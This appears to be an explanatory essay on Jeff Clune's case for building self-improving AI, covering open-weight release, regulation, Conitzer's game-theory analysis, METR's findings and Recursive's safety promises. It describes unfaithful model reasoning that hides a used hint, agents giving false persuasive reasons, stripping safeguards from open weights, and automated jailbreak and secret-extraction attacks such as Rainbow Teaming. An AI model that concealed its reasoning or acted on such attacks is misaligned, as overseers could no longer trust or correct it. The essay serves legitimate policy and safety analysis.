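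This is a good demonstration in favourable conditions. The agent learned from examples in which thoughts and actions nearly always matched, and it had no reason to hide its plans. A plan to pick up a ball is also much easier to detect than a plan to mislead a customer. Language models' written reasoning is less reliable. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a question, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Hu and Clune warn that an agent might copy people's habit of giving false but persuasive reasons, and that their method is not a complete safety solution for the real world.

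### Should developers release powerful models openly?

A monitor can stop an agent only if whoever runs the agent leaves the monitor on. This is one reason open release, which Scarfe and Clune discuss, is so controversial. Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model, then study and adapt it. But they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back.

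Supporters of open models worry about concentrated power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that rules restricting AI to a few organisations could undo centuries of progress towards an open society. It argues that wide access lets more people find and counter threats, as it has in cybersecurity, and that governments should regulate high-risk uses instead of models. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that open models also give start-ups and teachers tools they would otherwise lack, and let independent researchers test the models directly.

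The main argument against open release is that some misuse could be catastrophic. According to *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, once models can give serious help to people making biological weapons, releasing them openly would cause many expected deaths until better defences exist, such as proper screening of DNA orders. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is less worried about open models taking over the world, because the best of them are about six months behind the best closed models, and people could use the closed models to prepare if those were safe. This argument is much more convincing for takeover than for biological weapons, because six months is a short time to build defences against a new pathogen.

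Many proposals fall between full openness and a ban. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no common standard for deciding when to release a model, and recommends several levels of openness, depending on how safe a model has proved to be. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* reports that Anthropic regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good and wants narrower restrictions than a general ban.

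Clune's record suggests a similar position. His group published all the code, prompts and agents from its work on agent design. But he also signed a 2024 paper in Science recommending that governments be ready to require access controls for exceptionally capable systems, and security strong enough to keep out hackers working for foreign states. A developer could hardly meet those requirements while letting anyone download the weights.

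### What Clune wants governments to do

The Science paper is the most detailed set of policies that Clune has endorsed, and he cites it in his 2026 essay as evidence that he takes the risks seriously. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warn that society could permanently lose control of autonomous AI systems. They estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Their main demands are:

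- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Outside auditors should have full access to the most powerful models from the start of development, and governments should protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents.
- Developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers do, and should be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.
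- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if necessary.

Stricter rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities. Until such laws existed, companies would commit in advance to specific safety measures they would take if their models showed specific dangerous abilities.

Automatic triggers are sensible when nobody knows how fast AI will improve, but they depend on detecting the danger in advance. They would work badly in Clune's 2019 scenario, where an experiment suddenly succeeds with no more computation than earlier failures used. The paper's exemption for low-risk academic research could cover the early stages of such an experiment. General regulation might therefore miss the case Clune feared most, which is a strong reason for the safety research on AI-GAs that he asked for.

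The coalitions of democracies that Clune supports in the interview are also in some tension with his call for global protocols. Democracies could agree on rules more easily among themselves, but rules that leave out China would not cover one of the leading developers of AI. The Science paper has several Chinese co-authors and calls for international agreements to reduce racing between countries.

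When the paper came out, one co-author complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI companies, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). By late 2026, governments had met some of the paper's demands. In August, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models...*. The United States set up a voluntary system for examining models before release. It also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Lawfare (October 2026), in *The Many Open Questions...*, describes this as part of what is in practice a licensing system.

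International rules were much weaker. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the agreement set no common limits on risk and that neither the United States nor China had signed.

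## Why does Clune build self-improving AI despite the risks?

After the interview, Clune was a scientific advisor to LawZero from 2025 to 2026 and co-founded Recursive in January 2026, according to his CV. LawZero, a non-profit started by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, whereas Recursive aims to build AI that runs experiments and rewrites itself.

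Recursive Superintelligence announced its plans in May 2026. It had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, with fewer than 30 employees and no product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). On its home page, the company described its aim as "recursive self-improving superintelligence to automate knowledge discovery". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and "recursive" means each improved system helps make the next improvement. The company is starting with AI research and plans to move on to other sciences.

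In July, Amazon announced that Recursive would spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud computing over several years. Recursive introduced its first model, Flint, in October. Flint writes code and is small enough to run on a laptop. *Introducing Flint* says that a small team of people and AI agents built the model in under four months, and that the company's automated research system helped with nearly every part of the work.

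Clune defends this choice in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He writes that he has lost sleep over the question, and tells readers who worry about safety, "I am one of you." He gives three reasons. He thinks the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. He believes somebody will build self-improving AI anyway, so careful people should take part. And he thinks open-ended algorithms can help make AI safer.

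### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

Clune first points to existing suffering, such as parents losing children to leukaemia and people living without clean water. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance without further damage to the planet, and give everyone a nearly free personal education. He expects "massive disruption" on the way, and says society will have to rethink how it shares resources so that the poorest people benefit.

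The essay gives no probability of disaster and no method for weighing the benefit of curing diseases against the possible loss of civilisation. Others in the field have given estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Someone could accept that figure and still agree with Clune, but they would need to explain why the risk is worth taking on behalf of everyone else.

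Clune also compares a world with superintelligence to a world without it, when the practical choice may be between building it now and building it later. Suppose that success is worth *B*, a catastrophe costs *L*, and waiting costs *D*, mostly in lives that earlier cures would have saved. If waiting reduces the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *q*, building now is better only if:

*D* > (*p* − *q*)(*B* + *L*)

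If ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, for example, waiting would be worse only if the harm from the delay, *D*, exceeded a twentieth of the difference in value between success and catastrophe. *D* is certainly not zero, because Clune is right that people die while others wait. But human extinction would also prevent every later cure, so even a small reduction in risk could justify a long delay.

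The benefits might also arrive slowly. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic point out that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". All this assumes that waiting would make AI safer, but a pause by careful developers might achieve little if others carried on.

### Is self-improving AI inevitable?

Clune's second reason is that others will keep building self-improving AI even if he stops. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to analyse this kind of argument. He imagines two developers who each decide whether to start a self-improving system. A developer who builds one gains 1, and the expected damage to each developer is *r*. In one extreme case he considers, each project adds its own danger. In the other, self-improving AI is dangerous in general, and a second project adds no further danger.

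| Who builds | First developer's payoff if the dangers add up | First developer's payoff if the danger is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only the first | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Only the second | −*r* | −*r* |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When the dangers add up and *r* is 3/4, each developer does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and get −1/2, though both would have got 0 if neither had built. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *r* is above 1, even a selfish developer has no reason to build.

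The result is different when the danger is shared. With *r* at 3/2, a developer should build if the other does, because −1/2 is better than −3/2, but should hold back if the other holds back. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one insists on lighting candles, the other loses nothing by lighting some too, but it would be crazy for both to light candles when they could agree not to.

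Conitzer thinks this second game is closer to the case people make for going ahead. In it, believing that others will build can help cause them to. A respected researcher who calls self-improving AI inevitable and starts a company on that basis makes it a little more likely.

Recursive probably adds to the race in other ways. It publishes results that rivals can learn from, and its valuation shows investors that the idea can make money. Conitzer lists Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop as other start-ups in the same business. Still, the large laboratories were already using AI to speed up their research, with far more money and staff, so the race would probably not have been much slower without Recursive.

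The best reply on Clune's side is that a careful developer can reduce *r*, which Conitzer's model holds fixed. Few people know as much about open-ended algorithms as Clune does, and companies many times Recursive's size could adopt a safety method that works there. He has also advised the American, Canadian and European authorities on AI risks, and experience building these systems could improve that advice. But if Recursive is too small to speed up the race, it may also be too small to influence how other companies develop AI, and its ideas for making AI more capable can spread as easily as its safety ideas.

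Clune's argument also depends on whether governments could stop everyone at once. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

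Some developers say they want to slow down as well. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. The company has carried on in the meantime, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses it of having "two faces". Anthropic's behaviour fits Clune's prediction, since it is developing self-improving AI despite publicly fearing it. It also fits the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a binding rule could leave every developer better off.

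An American ban would not bind developers in China, so self-improving AI may well be inevitable. But it could arrive in two years or in thirty, and the extra time might make it safe. Clune signed a Science paper asking governments to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems, a request that would be pointless if nobody could stop it.

### How close are the large companies?

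The most detailed public evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

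METR's estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can check only part of this because METR had to leave out most of its most informative evidence, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster if published.

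*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than 50% of that acceleration to AI. In its model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI and compute is the computing power available for experiments. If AI doubled labour alone, progress would rise by only about 46%, because there would be no extra computing power to test the extra ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to buy more computing power, and some of the resulting progress comes from that purchase. Tadepalli also suggests that governments could slow such research by limiting computing power, which matters for Clune's claim of inevitability.

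Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts the whole framing and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. He also notes that METR has close ties to the AI industry and that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. Anthropic did, however, have a financial interest in looking like the leader.

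John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that models have helped write their successors' code for years, but that attempts to have AI improve AI had brought minor gains without big creative leaps. In the same article, Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that companies are now much closer to such leaps, and called the project "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision.

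Much of this disagreement is about whether the gains will compound. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its study, calculates that if they do, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, describes theoretical reasons to doubt that they will. One result suggests that a language model can't improve forever by training on its own output unless it keeps receiving information from outside or uses a different, symbolic kind of modelling. This objection is weaker against Recursive's approach than against most, because experiments provide outside information. But they also take time and computing power, which could still limit the pace.

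Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, gives a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor without human involvement. It is therefore reasonable for Clune to believe that others will build self-improving AI if he doesn't. This pace would also leave little time to find out whether his third reason is correct.

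### Can open-ended algorithms make AI safer?

Clune points to three methods that he or his colleagues at Recursive helped develop. All of them search for a model's weaknesses or unexpected abilities, much as POET searched for obstacle courses.

Samvelyan and colleagues introduced Rainbow Teaming in 2024. Their program keeps a grid of prompts meant to make a language model misbehave. One side of the grid lists kinds of harm, such as fraud or violence, and the other lists styles of attack, such as role play. In each round, a language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit another square. The target model answers it, and a judge model compares the answer with the one produced by the prompt already in that square. If the new answer is more harmful, the new prompt replaces the old one.

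The resulting attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against every model the researchers tested. Training a model to refuse them made it much more resistant, but a new search still found attacks that worked.

In Automated Capability Discovery, one model acts as a scientist, inventing tasks for another model or a copy of itself and recording surprising successes and failures. Lu, Hu and Clune used it to identify thousands of abilities in leading models, far more than a small team could have looked for by hand. Foundation Model Self-Play has language models write strategies for both sides of a contest. In one experiment, the attacker had to extract a secret from a protected language model. It got through six increasingly strong levels of defence, and the program then wrote new defences against those attacks.

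Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, draws a very optimistic conclusion from this kind of work. He told Thought Economics that any system has a fixed number of weak points and that the cost of attacking each one is falling towards zero, so a defender can try every attack first and close every gap.

A finite set can still be far too large to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Rainbow Teaming handles this by sorting attacks into kinds, but people choose the kinds, so it can miss a danger that fits none of them. Socher's argument also depends on the system staying the same while the defender works on it, but a self-improving system changes. Some gaps are slow to close even after someone finds them. In Socher's own example, defenders would counter an engineered virus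 with a vaccine, which people would still have to manufacture and distribute.

Testing already shows signs of falling behind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had judged that they had not.

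Clune's methods could help close this gap, because they become more capable as the models that run them improve. However, the judge model also has to improve. It can recognise bomb-making instructions but may miss a subtle flaw in an AI system cleverer than itself. Conitzer makes a related objection to handing all alignment research to AI. Building the AI that does the research would be the last alignment work people did, and any mistake in it could affect everything afterwards. He thinks some help from AI is a good idea, but regards relying on it completely as a "Hail Mary".

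### What has Recursive promised?

Clune's case for joining the race depends on Recursive being more careful than its rivals. At its launch, Recursive promised on its home page to "prioritize safety" throughout and to maximise the benefits of its system while reducing the risks. Clune says the company will expand its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful. Neither the home page nor the essay names a test that a system must pass, a result that would make the company stop, or an outsider who could check. The Science paper asked AI companies to commit to specifics like these in advance.

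The company now describes its goal on its website as "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Conitzer objects to the word "safe" because he thinks nobody yet understands the risks well enough to use it. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The members filled a spreadsheet with suggestions, from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring the AI would not send out probes and take over most of the universe.

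Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because people were imagining different futures. Some pictured a stronger version of today's software, while others pictured AI that runs its own factories, or AI whose ideas people can't follow at all. Recursive could make narrower commitments before settling which of these is most likely. It could say now what would make it halt an experiment, and let outside auditors check whether it does.
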